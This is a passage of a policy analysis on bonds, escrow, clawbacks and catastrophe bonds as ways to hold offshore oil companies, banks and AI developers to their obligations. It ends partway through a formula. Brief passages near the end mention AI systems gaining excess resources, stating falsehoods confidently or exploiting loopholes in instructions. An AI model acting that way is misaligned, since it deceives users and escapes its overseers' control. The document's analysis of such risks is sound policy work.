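Removing an offshore platform costs far more than plugging a well on land. The largest platforms can cost more than $200 million each to remove, and removing all active US offshore facilities would cost an estimated $35 billion to $41 billion, according to Mondaq's *Move To Cut Red Tape For Offshore Oil And Gas Industry* (2026). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) requires a basic bond from every leaseholder and can demand more from those it considers financially weak. The law firm Bracewell's *BOEM Proposes To Loosen Supplemental Financial Assurance Requirements* (2026) traces nearly a decade of changes under Obama, Trump and Biden in how the bureau decides who must post more.

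The Biden administration's 2024 rule would have required a company to post security unless it had an investment-grade credit rating or its proved reserves were worth at least three times the cost of removing the related facilities. The security would have needed to be large enough to have a 70% chance of covering the full cost. BOEM estimated that companies would need to provide an additional $6.9 billion.

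In March 2026, the Trump administration proposed to undo most of this. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026) would lower the credit threshold from BBB− to BB−, which is below investment grade, and require an amount with only a 50% chance of covering the clean-up cost. A company would also be exempt if a previous owner of the lease had a high enough credit rating, because previous owners can remain liable for the clean-up. BOEM expects the changes to reduce the required security by about $6.2 billion, or 90% of what the 2024 rule had added.

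Supporters of the change say taxpayers were never at much risk. Opportune (2026), a consultancy, calls taxpayers' offshore losses so far minuscule. But the US Government Accountability Office warned in 2024 that BOEM should require larger bonds. Both could be right, since most of the costs are still to come and small past losses are weak evidence of how much taxpayers will have to pay.

A bond is meant to protect the taxpayer and to give the operator something to lose. Relying on previous owners also mainly achieves the first. If Shell or Chevron once owned the platform and can pay to remove it, the taxpayer is protected, but the current operator has little at stake because another company will pay if the operator goes bankrupt. Previous owners have a reason to choose buyers carefully, but they have little influence over a buyer after the sale.

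The 2024 rule is still formally in force, but regulators never fully implemented it, and a lawsuit against it by states and industry groups is on hold, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposes Amendments To Its 2024 Offshore Financial Assurance Rule* (2026). The comment period for the replacement closed on 15 May 2026, according to BOEM's *Financial Assurance Requirements for the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*. No final rule seems to have followed by early autumn.

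The government may also weaken the removal duty that the bonds secure. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026) reports that the Interior Department plans a rule for 2027 that would make it the default to tip old platforms onto the seabed. Some scientists think this could be good for marine life. It would also save the companies hundreds of millions of dollars, including companies that had priced their leases expecting to pay for full removal.

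### Bonds against uncertain damage

A well bond covers work that everyone knows the operator will have to do. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed extending bonds to damage that might never happen. Before starting a risky project, a company would deposit enough to cover the worst damage that seemed plausible given current knowledge. The deposit would earn interest, and the regulator would return part of the money as evidence accumulated that the worst case was less bad than feared. If damage occurred, the regulator would spend the deposit on repair and compensation.

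Suppose the worst plausible damage from a new chemical is $500 million. The maker deposits that amount. If later research shows that the chemical breaks down quickly and could do at most $200 million of damage, the maker gets $300 million back. The burden of proof is on the company to show that its product is safe, not on the public to show that it is dangerous. Under ordinary liability, a company may prefer not to know how dangerous its product is. With a bond, it can recover money by showing that the product is less dangerous than first assumed, or by redesigning it to be safer.

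*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), by Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy, describes several problems with bonds. A deposit large enough to cover the worst case ties up money that the company needs for its business, and lenders may not replace it on reasonable terms. The company and the holder of the deposit may disagree about whether damage occurred and who caused it, which leads to expensive disputes over forfeiture. The holder also has its own moral hazard, because it gains by declaring a breach and keeping the deposit.

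Regulators holding oil and coal bonds have mostly been tempted to be too lenient with companies. New Mexico left its bonds unchanged for 40 years, and Wyoming settled for a fraction of what Alpha had promised. BOEM says it aims to protect taxpayers without discouraging offshore investment. A regulator that wants an industry to grow may ask for too little at the start and then hesitate to collect. Having an independent custodian hold the money prevents seizure without cause, but it doesn't correct a bond that was too small.

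In *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, Dana and Wiseman combine assurance bonds with insurance to deal with both the certain and the uncertain risks of hydraulic fracturing. The combination makes sense because a bond ties up the full sum for every company, while an insurer can hold much less than the total it covers if its customers are unlikely to have accidents at the same time.

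### Which AI duties resemble plugging a well

Most of what makes a well bond work is missing for AI, because a catastrophe may never happen and its cost is hard to estimate. Regulators have plugged enough wells to know roughly what the next one will cost. A developer and its regulator could disagree about the cost of the worst plausible AI catastrophe by a factor of a thousand. Under Costanza and Perrings's scheme, the developer would also have to show that the worst case can't happen, and no current test of a model can show that.

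Bonds of the necessary size would be expensive too. The Interior Department expects its offshore proposal to save companies about $484 million a year, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations* (2026). That is almost 8% of the $6.2 billion reduction in security. At that annual rate, a $10 billion bond would cost an AI developer about $780 million a year, more than 15 times the $50 million of safety work it was meant to encourage. A developer with a better credit rating than the offshore companies might pay much less, but the surety would be covering a risk it had never priced before.

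Catastrophe bonds put investors' money at risk instead of the developer's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that someone still has to measure the risk before selling one, and that AI companies know much more about it than the market does. A surety for an AI company would have the same problem. Texas sureties could look at a driller's accounts and record of violations, which turned out to be informative enough to matter.

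Some duties of an AI developer are more like plugging a well, because they are specific, foreseeable and possible to price. If a developer goes bankrupt, somebody must protect its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft or delete them, keep investigating incidents, and answer people who report harm. A company in financial trouble will be tempted to cut this work. A bond could pay a custodian to take over, and the regulator could set its amount based on the cost of secure storage and staff. The bond would do little to stop a financially healthy developer from training a dangerous model, but it would cover work that might otherwise go undone, at a price developers could afford.

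The Texas result might also carry over only partly to AI, because some of the benefit came from better operators replacing bad ones. Thousands of companies drilled for oil in Texas, so when one left, others could take over its leases. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If one left, its staff, chips and perhaps its models would go to the rest, and the regulator could not be sure that those companies were more careful.

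### A bond for AI agents

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a system in which the people an AI agent affects decide, period by period, whether it may run. Before each period, the company deploying the agent places a bond in escrow. People contribute a special currency for or against letting the agent run. The system scores each side by adding the square roots of its contributions and squaring the total, so many small contributors can outweigh a single large one. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce a score of 100, while one opponent who gives 36 produces a score of 36.

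If the supporters win by a sufficient margin and the agent has passed an independent safety check, the system issues a licence for a limited amount of computing power, and the chips enforce the limit. Afterwards, the hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computing power it used, but not whether the agent harmed anyone. An auditor or a court-like body decides that, and the parties can challenge the finding. If a finding of harm stands, the company forfeits the bond to the people harmed.

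The company has a reason to accept this because its liability is capped at the bond as long as the agent stays within the licence, and is unlimited otherwise. But the cap recreates the judgment-proof problem by contract. Suppose the bond is $20 million and the agent could do $200 million of damage within the licence. Victims would bear the remaining $180 million. A precaution that cuts the chance of this damage by one percentage point is therefore worth $2 million to society but only $200,000 to the company. To avoid this problem, the bond has to be close to the largest harm the agent could do within the licence, but Chandra and colleagues leave its size to whoever designs the scheme.

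The compensation rule is also odd. Only people who contributed to stopping the agent can receive a share of the bond, so someone who trusted the agent and was harmed by it gets nothing. The amount depends on the harm, not on the contribution, so a token objection is enough to qualify. Sensible people might object to every agent as insurance, which would make the vote less informative.

Chandra and colleagues restrict the scheme to agents whose effects are reversible and whose results someone can check, such as software that allocates electricity on a local grid. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, and they consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit. Bonds on wells work under similar conditions. An AI regulator could learn how to define harm and settle disputes from small schemes like this, but the paper contains only a model and proofs, with no trial.

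### Small companies and open models

Bonds favour companies with money. In Texas, 28% of the smallest producers left the industry in the year bonds became compulsory. *Dept of Interior Proposes Revisions to Rules Licensing Producers* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley in the National Law Review, says the 2024 rule restricted new offshore drilling to the largest and best capitalised companies. Regulators never fully implemented that rule, so any such effect must have come mainly from companies expecting to have to comply.

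Accountable.US (2023), an advocacy group, offers Wyoming as a counterexample. After the state raised its bonds, oil production on state land increased, and companies, including small local ones, drilled hundreds of new wells. But without a comparison group, this doesn't show that the bonds were harmless, because higher oil prices or better drilling methods could have outweighed any harm they did.

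Losing small producers did limited damage in Texas, where larger companies took over the better wells and the oil price depends on a world market. But in AI, a new competitor might offer something the incumbents don't, including a safer design. A regulator could spare small companies by requiring bonds only above some level of computing power or capability. It could also set up a pool, as Wyoming has done for oil companies, so that a young company doesn't have to find a surety on its own. A pool screens applicants only if it can turn away careless ones or charge them more.

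Bonds pose a different problem for developers that publish their model weights. A driller gets its bond back once it plugs the well, but a developer can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. If the bond covered all later harm, there would be no sensible date to release it, and the developer would have to pay a surety indefinitely for a model that may earn it nothing. The developer also couldn't see what users had changed or switch off a dangerous version. Requiring such a bond would effectively stop most developers from publishing weights, though perhaps not a large company that publishes models to support another business.

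A narrower bond could end a fixed time after release and cover only the developer's duties before release, such as completing specified tests and reporting the results accurately. Another option is to require bonds from companies that run the model for customers. These companies can monitor its use and shut it down, but they may be unable to repair a flaw from training. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on a private machine would also post no bond.

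## Do clawbacks on pay and subsidies change behaviour?

A performance bond puts a company's money at risk, but people inside the company decide how long to test a model and when to release it. Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators have tried to put the pay of bankers who make comparable decisions at risk. Their rules clearly changed how banks pay staff, but the evidence that they made banks safer is mixed. Governments have also attached clawbacks to subsidies, but have often let companies keep money they could have taken back.

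### Bank bonuses after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a banker could earn a large bonus when a risky bet succeeded and lose little when it failed. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes UK rules that now require banks to defer part of each bonus. If something goes wrong, banks can cancel the unpaid part (malus) or take back what they have already paid (clawback). The rules apply to "material risk-takers", the staff whose decisions can affect the soundness of the whole bank.

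In October 2025, UK regulators set a minimum deferral of four years for all material risk-takers in the Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025). Some senior managers previously had to wait seven years. The regulators had first proposed five years for senior managers, but reduced this to four after banks responded. Their internal analysis found that 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking in recent years came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. They also wanted to match other countries' rules and help UK banks recruit.

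The 70% figure is probably too high, because the analysis can't include bad outcomes that nobody has discovered yet. Banks can also pay out the deferred money gradually. Under the old rules, a bank had to defer £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus. Now it must defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000, and it can pay a quarter of that each year. By the start of the fourth year, only £117,000 is still unpaid, although more than a fifth of bad outcomes surface during that year.

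Regulators respond that banks should freeze all of a person's unpaid awards while investigating them, and can still claw back money afterwards. But clawing back money is harder than cancelling an unpaid award. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2023) points out that executives have often spent the money by then, and that Goldman Sachs had only partial success in recovering pay after a bribery case. The group would prefer a collective fund of deferred pay that staff forfeit if the bank fails or is fined for misconduct.

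The regulators also hope that shorter deferral will lead banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). Banks can cut bonuses much faster than salaries, so a less strict deferral rule might leave more pay at risk.

### The US rule on accounting errors

The US rule for listed companies has a much narrower trigger. If a company corrects its past accounts, it must recover any bonus executives received in the previous three years because of the wrong numbers, even if the error was an honest mistake. For example, the retailer Macy's recovered $600,000 in 2025 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery expenses, according to the Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025).

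Companies rarely recover pay. The National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counts 235 companies that reported correcting an error in 2025, 90 of which indicated they had analysed whether to recover pay. Companies invoked their clawback policies in eight cases, up from two in 2024. Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) reports four more recoveries in the first half of 2026. Many corrections don't affect the figures that determined anyone's bonus, so the low rate doesn't prove that companies are lenient.

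The rule may still have changed behaviour. The Leeds researchers compared companies that had to adopt a clawback policy with companies that already had one. The newly covered companies hired more accountants, paid higher audit fees and published their results faster. Their chief executives' pay did not rise to compensate. It is too early to say whether these companies make fewer accounting errors, since errors often take years to surface.

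An earlier study by Lilian Chan and colleagues (2015) suggests that clawbacks can also change behaviour in unwelcome ways. After US companies adopted them voluntarily, managers became less likely to reach profit targets by manipulating the accounts, but more likely to do so by changing the business itself, for instance by cutting research spending. Cutting safety work would similarly improve this year's results without making the accounts wrong. If an AI developer caused a catastrophe but its accounts were accurate, the US rule would let its executives keep their bonuses.

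### How shareholders can undo the rules

Whoever writes a manager's employment contract may not share the regulator's goal. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) models a bank whose shareholders expect a bailout if it fails. The shareholders therefore want less careful risk management than society does, and they design the manager's pay accordingly. A deferral rule changes one term of the contract, but the shareholders can adjust the others.

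In the model, any restriction on pay works like a tax on the shareholders, because it stops them from using the cheapest contract. The restriction makes the bank safer only if it raises the cost of motivating ordinary care by more than it raises the cost of motivating thorough care.

An invented example shows how this can go either way. Suppose rivals would pay an employee $1 million, so the bank must offer a package worth that much today. Ordinary care costs the employee $30,000 in effort and thorough care costs $40,000. An employee who shirks loses, on average, 1% of the deferred pay for every year the bank holds it. Each year's delay adds 5% to what the bank has to pay, because the employee is less patient than the shareholders. (The example ignores the extra $10,000 that the employee would want for the harder work.)

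Without a rule, shareholders defer the whole pay package for three years if they want ordinary care and for four if they want thorough care. The last row of the table is for the case where the bank must defer salary as well as bonus and make both depend on the outcome.

| Rule | Cost of delay with ordinary care | With thorough care | Extra cost of thorough care |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $158,000 | $216,000 | $58,000 |
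| At least 4 years | $162,000 | $216,000 | $54,000 |
| At least 10 years | $189,000 | $252,000 | $63,000 |
| At least 10 years, salary included | $629,000 | $629,000 | $0 |

The four-year rule adds nothing to the cost of thorough care, since shareholders who want it would delay the bonus by four years anyway. It makes ordinary care slightly more expensive, so thorough care becomes relatively cheaper. The ten-year rule makes thorough care relatively more expensive. With a ten-year delay, a deferred bonus worth $300,000 is enough to motivate ordinary care and one worth $400,000 is enough for thorough care, and the bank pays the rest of the package as salary. Thorough care therefore costs more under this rule because the bank has to delay a larger bonus.

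This matches Hoffmann and colleagues' general finding. Moderate deferral reliably increases care only if staff have good outside options, which determine what the pay package must be worth. Otherwise, shareholders can motivate more care with a larger bonus instead of a later one, and the rule's effect depends on how quickly bad outcomes reveal careless work. A long enough deferral reduces care in every case.

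A clawback on bonuses adds nothing in the model, because shareholders who have to defer a bonus will make it depend on the outcome anyway. They can also move money from bonuses into salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. A clawback that covers salary can prevent this, but the last row of the table shows how expensive that might be.

Hoffmann and colleagues therefore think regulators should first require banks to fund themselves with more equity, so that shareholders bear more of the loss. Shareholders with more to lose would write safer pay contracts, and they know their staff better than a regulator does. Barclays alone had 1,746 employees covered by the pay rules, and a deferral period that suits a trader may not suit a risk manager.

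### What happened at the banks

UK banks adjusted other parts of pay when they had to defer bonuses for longer. In 2016, regulators raised the minimum deferral period from three years to five or seven for some senior staff and left it at three for everyone else. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) compared the two groups using data from six large banks. Total pay rose more for the staff who had to wait longer, which suggests that the banks compensated them for the delay. The banks also cut the share of these employees' bonuses that they deferred voluntarily. The two groups differed in seniority, so the rule change may not explain all of the result.

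A cap on bonuses had a similar effect. From 2014, the European Union limited bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that banks made up for the cap by raising executives' fixed pay. It found no fall in risk-taking, though it calls that evidence only suggestive. At the six UK banks, fixed pay also grew much faster for staff whose bonuses came close to the 200% limit, and their total pay did not clearly fall.

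The UK abolished its bonus cap in October 2023. *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) compares UK banks with EU banks that kept the cap. Total pay for top managers at the UK banks rose by about 18.7% relative to the EU banks, with variable pay up 32.1% and fixed pay down 15.4%. Measures of extreme losses did not immediately worsen, but UK banks took on more debt and their share prices became 15% to 22% more sensitive to movements in the overall market. A decade after 2013, the banks that had relied most on bonuses that year returned to them most strongly.

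A cap limits the size of a bonus but doesn't make it depend on later losses, so these studies are better evidence of how banks rearrange pay than of whether clawbacks work. The UK pay code of 2010 is a closer test because it required deferral. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that after the code, UK banks' contribution to risk in the financial system rose less than that of other UK companies, but that more chief executives left voluntarily. De Angelis and colleagues note that the difference in risk disappears when UK banks are compared with EU or US banks.

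US evidence is more favourable. In 2010, US politicians and regulators pressed banks to make pay more long-term and to reward risk-taking less. *Impact of Increased Regulatory Focus on CEO Pay and Bank Risk* (Da, James and Palia, 2025) concludes that this pressure made bank shares less risky. However, regulators tightened many other rules in the same years, which makes any study of this period hard to interpret. An expert opinion published by the Swiss Federal Department of Finance recommends clawbacks and longer deferral for Swiss banks but warns against overstating what clawbacks achieve, which seems a sensible balance.

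### Experiments with bonuses

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a pay rule from everything else that changes at a bank. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment for the Bank of England. Participants first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They were then randomly assigned to different bonus schemes and invested for an imaginary bank, with real cash bonuses.

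Participants whose bonus simply rose with the return took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those with a capped bonus, or a malus rule that cancelled the bonus if the project failed in the next period, chose high-risk assets less often. But when the experimenters paid bonuses only to participants who reached a high target, everyone took more risk, and the differences between the schemes were no longer statistically significant.

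The experiment also measured effort by letting participants do tedious arithmetic to reveal more investment options. Almost 20% of the capped group attempted no calculations, compared with 9% of the group with proportional bonuses and 7% of the malus group. Malus therefore seems better than a cap if the regulator wants people to work hard as well as carefully.

In a further experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane paid some of them according to how well they did compared with their peers. This competition greatly weakened the effect of both the cap and malus. But participants took less risk when their bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss. The stakes in these experiments were small, and no participant's career was at risk.

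The results are still a warning for AI companies, where the most obvious high target is to release the best model before a rival does. A company that adds a malus clause to its bonuses could cancel out the benefit by also paying its staff to meet that target.

### Pay and vesting at AI companies

Hoffmann and colleagues find that moderate deferral works when staff have excellent outside options, as AI researchers do. AI companies already defer much of their staff's pay. Shares at technology start-ups usually vest over about four years, which means staff earn them gradually by staying. An AI company could add a malus clause to unvested shares without making anyone wait longer, so it would have to compensate staff only for the added risk of losing them.

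The clause might not be strong enough. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in unvested shares, all of which the company would cancel after a catastrophe, and skipping a month of tests raises the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. Skipping the tests then costs the engineer $50,000 on average. But if the earlier release raises the value of the shares by 1%, the engineer gains $100,000. Stock options can make this worse because their value can rise by a larger percentage than the share price. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka describe a similar result for banks, which can bring back excessive risk-taking despite a clawback rule by offering bonuses that rise more than proportionally with returns.

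A rival AI company can also remove the engineer's stake in what happens to the old employer's models. It can hire the engineer and replace the shares lost by leaving with new ones that don't depend on those models. Banks also replace recruits' lost awards, so UK rules require large banks to let a recruit's previous employer reduce the replacement awards. Without a similar law or agreement for AI companies, a malus clause would mostly affect the people who stay.

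Companies may also use forfeiture to silence former employees. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel former employees' vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Such a threat would discourage the people who know most about a company's safety work from talking about it. A safety clause should therefore rule out forfeiture for speaking to regulators or the public, and an outside panel should decide whether the conditions for forfeiture have been met.

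Microsoft, which develops its own AI models and sells OpenAI's, is the best-documented case of a large AI company tying pay to something close to safety. After a US government review board criticised its security, Microsoft promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress towards security milestones. From July 2024, cybersecurity made up one-third of each senior leader's individual evaluation for their bonus, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024).

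One-third of an evaluation is a small part of an executive's total pay. Half of Microsoft executive Judson Althoff's 2025 cash bonus depended on financial results and half on operational goals, including security, according to his profile on the data aggregator Fintool. If security still counted for a third of the operational half, it determined one-sixth of a target bonus of about $2.5 million, or roughly $400,000. Microsoft executives receive most of their pay in shares, whose value depends far more on sales and profits than on security.

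The board has also cut pay outside the formula. Microsoft's 2024 statement to shareholders records that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the company's security problems and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% that year, to $79.1 million.

Microsoft's arrangement mainly rewards progress on a security plan, so it resembles a milestone payment more than a clawback. It also covers attacks on Microsoft and its customers, not the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. Other developers may have stronger arrangements, but unlisted companies generally don't have to publish executive pay, so outsiders often can't tell whether vesting there depends on anything except staying employed.

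### Clawbacks on public subsidies

Besides using escrow or a clawback, a government can pay a subsidy in instalments as the company reaches milestones. *Adding a Stick to the Carrot* (Larry Ledebur and Douglas Woodward, 1990) also describes recalibration, in which a government changes the subsidy or the company's promise when circumstances change. Recalibration can let a company escape its promise without formally breaking it.

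The US CHIPS Act of 2022, which provided $39 billion to encourage domestic chip manufacturing, combines milestones with clawbacks. The Commerce Department sets dates for starting and finishing each factory and can recover up to the whole award if the company misses them. A company must also repay the money if it significantly expands chip production in China within ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip, or knowingly shares sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations. The department may waive recovery for delays that the company couldn't foresee or control, but it must notify Congress.

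These promises are easy to check because everyone can see whether a factory exists, but they have still proved negotiable. In August 2025, the US government converted $8.9 billion in grants for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%. Intel announced that the clawback and profit-sharing terms on another $2.2 billion, which it had already received, would no longer apply. A government that owns part of a company has less reason to take money from it, because as a shareholder it bears part of the loss.

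Governments can err in the other direction too. In the same month, the Commerce Department moved to reclaim up to $7.4 billion that the previous administration had committed to Natcast, a non-profit set up to run a chip research centre. The department said the arrangement itself had been unlawful. Companies that fear such reversals will value any promise of future money less.

US states and cities have used clawbacks for longer, usually to secure jobs. After General Motors closed its Lordstown factory in 2019, Ohio recovered part of the more than $60 million in tax credits it had given the company to keep the factory open longer than it did. In 2020, the state ordered General Motors to repay $28 million and invest another $12 million in the area.

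Wisconsin protected itself better by delaying payment. In 2017, it offered the electronics manufacturer Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory complex, payable only as jobs and investment appeared. Foxconn missed its early hiring targets and did not receive the credits tied to them. In 2021, the two sides replaced the deal with one worth up to $80 million. By then, local governments had bought land and built infrastructure for the project, and they could not undo that spending.

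These cases are well known because the companies failed visibly, so they don't show how often governments recover money. No US agency seems to publish a national count. In 2012, Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies, reviewed 238 state programmes and found that most required companies to report their results, but many agencies did not verify the reports. An agency that does not check whether a company kept its promise will rarely have grounds to recover anything.

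Governments that find a breach also have reasons not to demand repayment. A company that has missed its hiring target may cut more jobs if it has to repay the subsidy, and demanding the money draws attention to a politician's failed project. Other companies may invest in a more lenient state instead. The company may also have no money left. Rhode Island guaranteed $75 million in borrowing for 38 Studios, a video game developer that went bankrupt in 2012. Much of the money the state recovered came from suing people and firms involved in the deal.

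This reluctance weakens the incentive from the start. If a government discovers half of all breaches, tries to collect in half of those cases and then recovers half the money, the expected loss from a $100 million clawback is only $12.5 million. An AI regulator would face the same pressures, and might also have to punish a developer whose models the government uses.

### A workable escrowed safety subsidy

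With escrow, the developer isn't paid if the government does nothing, so officials don't have to take money back. An escrowed subsidy can therefore work even if officials dislike confrontation, provided somebody else decides whether the developer has earned the money.

Take the earlier example of a safety programme that costs $90 million if the developer does it thoroughly and $30 million if it does a thin version that looks the same on paper. The regulator could offer $115 million on these terms:

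| Amount | When the developer receives it | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | On signing | Nothing further |
| $70 million | In instalments over three years | Audits of each milestone |
| $30 million | Two years after the last milestone | A repeat audit, and no finding of false evidence or a concealed incident |

Suppose thorough work passes 95% of the audits and thin work passes 20%. Suppose also that the developer waits about a year on average between spending money and receiving it, and that its cost of capital is six percentage points a year above the interest rate on the escrow account. The developer gains about $15 million from the thorough programme and $4 million from the thin one. But if thin work passed half the audits, the thin programme would earn it $32 million. Thin work becomes more profitable than thorough work once it passes more than about 31% of the audits, so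 a regulator should test its auditors before offering the subsidy.

The milestones should therefore be tests that a developer can't pass with paperwork. A team chosen by the regulator could try to steal a decoy file from the servers that hold the model weights. An independent laboratory could repeat the developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, using questions the developer has never seen. Inspectors could plant simulated incidents in the developer's internal systems and count how many its staff find and report. This last test rewards the monitoring that a penalty for near misses would discourage. The developer should lose none of the subsidy for an incident it reports promptly, but should lose the final $30 million if it hides one.

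A custodian bank that does no other business with the developer should hold the money in short-term government debt. The contract should put the money in a trust that neither the developer's creditors nor a later government can easily reach. Any money the developer fails to earn should go to the treasury's general funds, so that the regulator doesn't profit from failing the developer. The interest should go to whoever receives the money.

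The custodian should release each instalment within 60 days of a successful audit. It should hold the final $30 million for two years, because OpenAI disclosed one of its incidents 11 months after it happened and others may take longer to surface. After that, it should pay automatically unless the regulator has opened a formal investigation. An investigation should freeze only the amount in dispute, and the freeze should end after a year unless the appeal panel extends it. Otherwise, a regulator could withhold money indefinitely without proving anything.

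The developer should be able to appeal within 30 days to a three-person panel. Each side would choose one member, and those two would choose the chair. The panel would need permission to see confidential model data. It would decide within 90 days whether the auditors followed the agreed procedure and whether an event met the contract's definition, and it could release part of the money if the developer partly met a milestone. It should not consider whether losing the money would hurt the developer, because governments have waived clawbacks for that reason. If an outside event makes a milestone impossible, the panel could extend the deadline, but it should publish its reasons.

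Small developers may still struggle to finance the work while they wait for the money. The regulator could help by paying more on signing, as long as it keeps the full $100 million in escrow. An extra $10 million on signing would raise the payoff of the thorough and thin programmes equally, so it would help the developer pay its staff without making thin work any more attractive.

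## Can investors hold the stake in place of the developer?

Escrow and performance bonds put the developer's or a surety's money at risk. Outside investors could put up the money instead by buying a catastrophe bond, a security whose holders lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Victims could then draw on the money even if the developer were bankrupt. But the developer doesn't lose the principal, so the bond gives the developer a reason to be careful only if careful developers pay investors less.

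### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the money. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from the vehicle, which keeps the proceeds as collateral in safe assets such as government debt. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon of, say, 12%, or $12 million, on top of the interest the collateral earns. After three years without a disaster, the investors get their $100 million back. If a disaster triggers the bonds, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to victims and the investors bear the loss.

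If the trigger has a 2% chance of firing each year, the investors lose $2 million a year on average and collect $12 million, so they earn $10 million for bearing the risk. Unlike a surety, they can't reclaim their loss from the developer. The developer can't spend the collateral, so the bond is insurance and not a way to raise money.

Jamaica has used such a bond successfully. According to the World Bank (2025), which issued the bond, the payout depended on a storm's path and central air pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center. Nine days after Hurricane Melissa made landfall in October 2025, an outside firm confirmed that Jamaica was due the full $150 million.

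The replacement bond covers $200 million. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes a map of 19 boxes, each with its own pressure threshold. If a storm's pressure is below a box's threshold when it crosses that box, the bond pays out at least 30%, and more for stronger storms. Investors receive 6.75% a year for an expected loss of 2.48%, so the cover costs about $13.5 million a year and pays out an average of about $5 million a year.

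### Reti and Weil's proposal

Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose a similar bond for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They argue that ordinary insurers can't cover extreme AI risks because there is no stable record of past losses and one event could exceed any single insurer's capital. Developers might buy the bond's cover voluntarily to protect themselves against lawsuits, or regulators could require it for a licence.

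Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. As with a credit rating, a better score would mean a lower coupon. Reti and Weil propose basing the index on the work of testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. Reti has a commercial interest in this kind of scoring. AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti* describes him as co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk.

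The proposal covers three kinds of trigger: damages awarded by a court, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, and total AI losses across the industry. An industry-wide trigger avoids arguments about which company was responsible, but spreads the cost of one developer's failure over all of them. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. For example, a measurable event could freeze the money in escrow, and a court could later decide whether to release it.

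They estimate the coupon by adding the expected yearly loss to a multiple of that loss, which compensates investors for uncertainty. With an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

Five developers paying about $10 million a year each would provide $50 million a year, enough to support about $350 million of collateral at a 14% coupon or $500 million at 10%. Reti and Weil think $10 million is plausible because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, though they give no source for that figure. They think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

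Cyber catastrophe bonds, probably the closest existing product, suggest that the coupon is reasonable but may be too low at first. Artemis reports that by the end of 2025 the insurer Beazley had sold one class of cyber bond with an expected loss of 2.05% and a coupon of 10.5%. Investors usually divide the whole coupon by the expected loss to get a multiple, and on that basis Reti and Weil's figure is 5 to 7. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives multiples of 5.1 to 8.5 for Beazley's latest bonds, but 10.5 to 11.3 for two classes it issued in 2024, when investors knew the product less well. The average multiple for property bonds in 2025 was 2.97. If investors demanded a multiple of 11 for the first AI bonds, the coupon would be 22%, and $50 million a year would pay the coupon on only about $227 million of collateral.

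### Letting developers write the trigger

A separate 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", would let the developer choose the trigger, but before selling the bond the developer would have to state exactly which harmful outcome releases the money. The bonds are aimed at misbehaviour by current AI systems, such as stating falsehoods confidently or exploiting loopholes in instructions, rather than at extreme catastrophes. The designers argue that no regulator could list every kind of misbehaviour in advance and that a fixed list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate the developer's risk management and its proposed trigger, and investors would use the ratings to decide what yield to demand.

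The designers support this with a model of the bond's price. Let μ be the impact that investors expect an AI system to have, *s* their uncertainty about it, and τ the trigger, which is a harmful impact and so a negative number. Investors lose everything if the actual impact is τ or worse. The model uses a bell-shaped probability distribution, the logistic, which makes the chance of that

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/*s*)).

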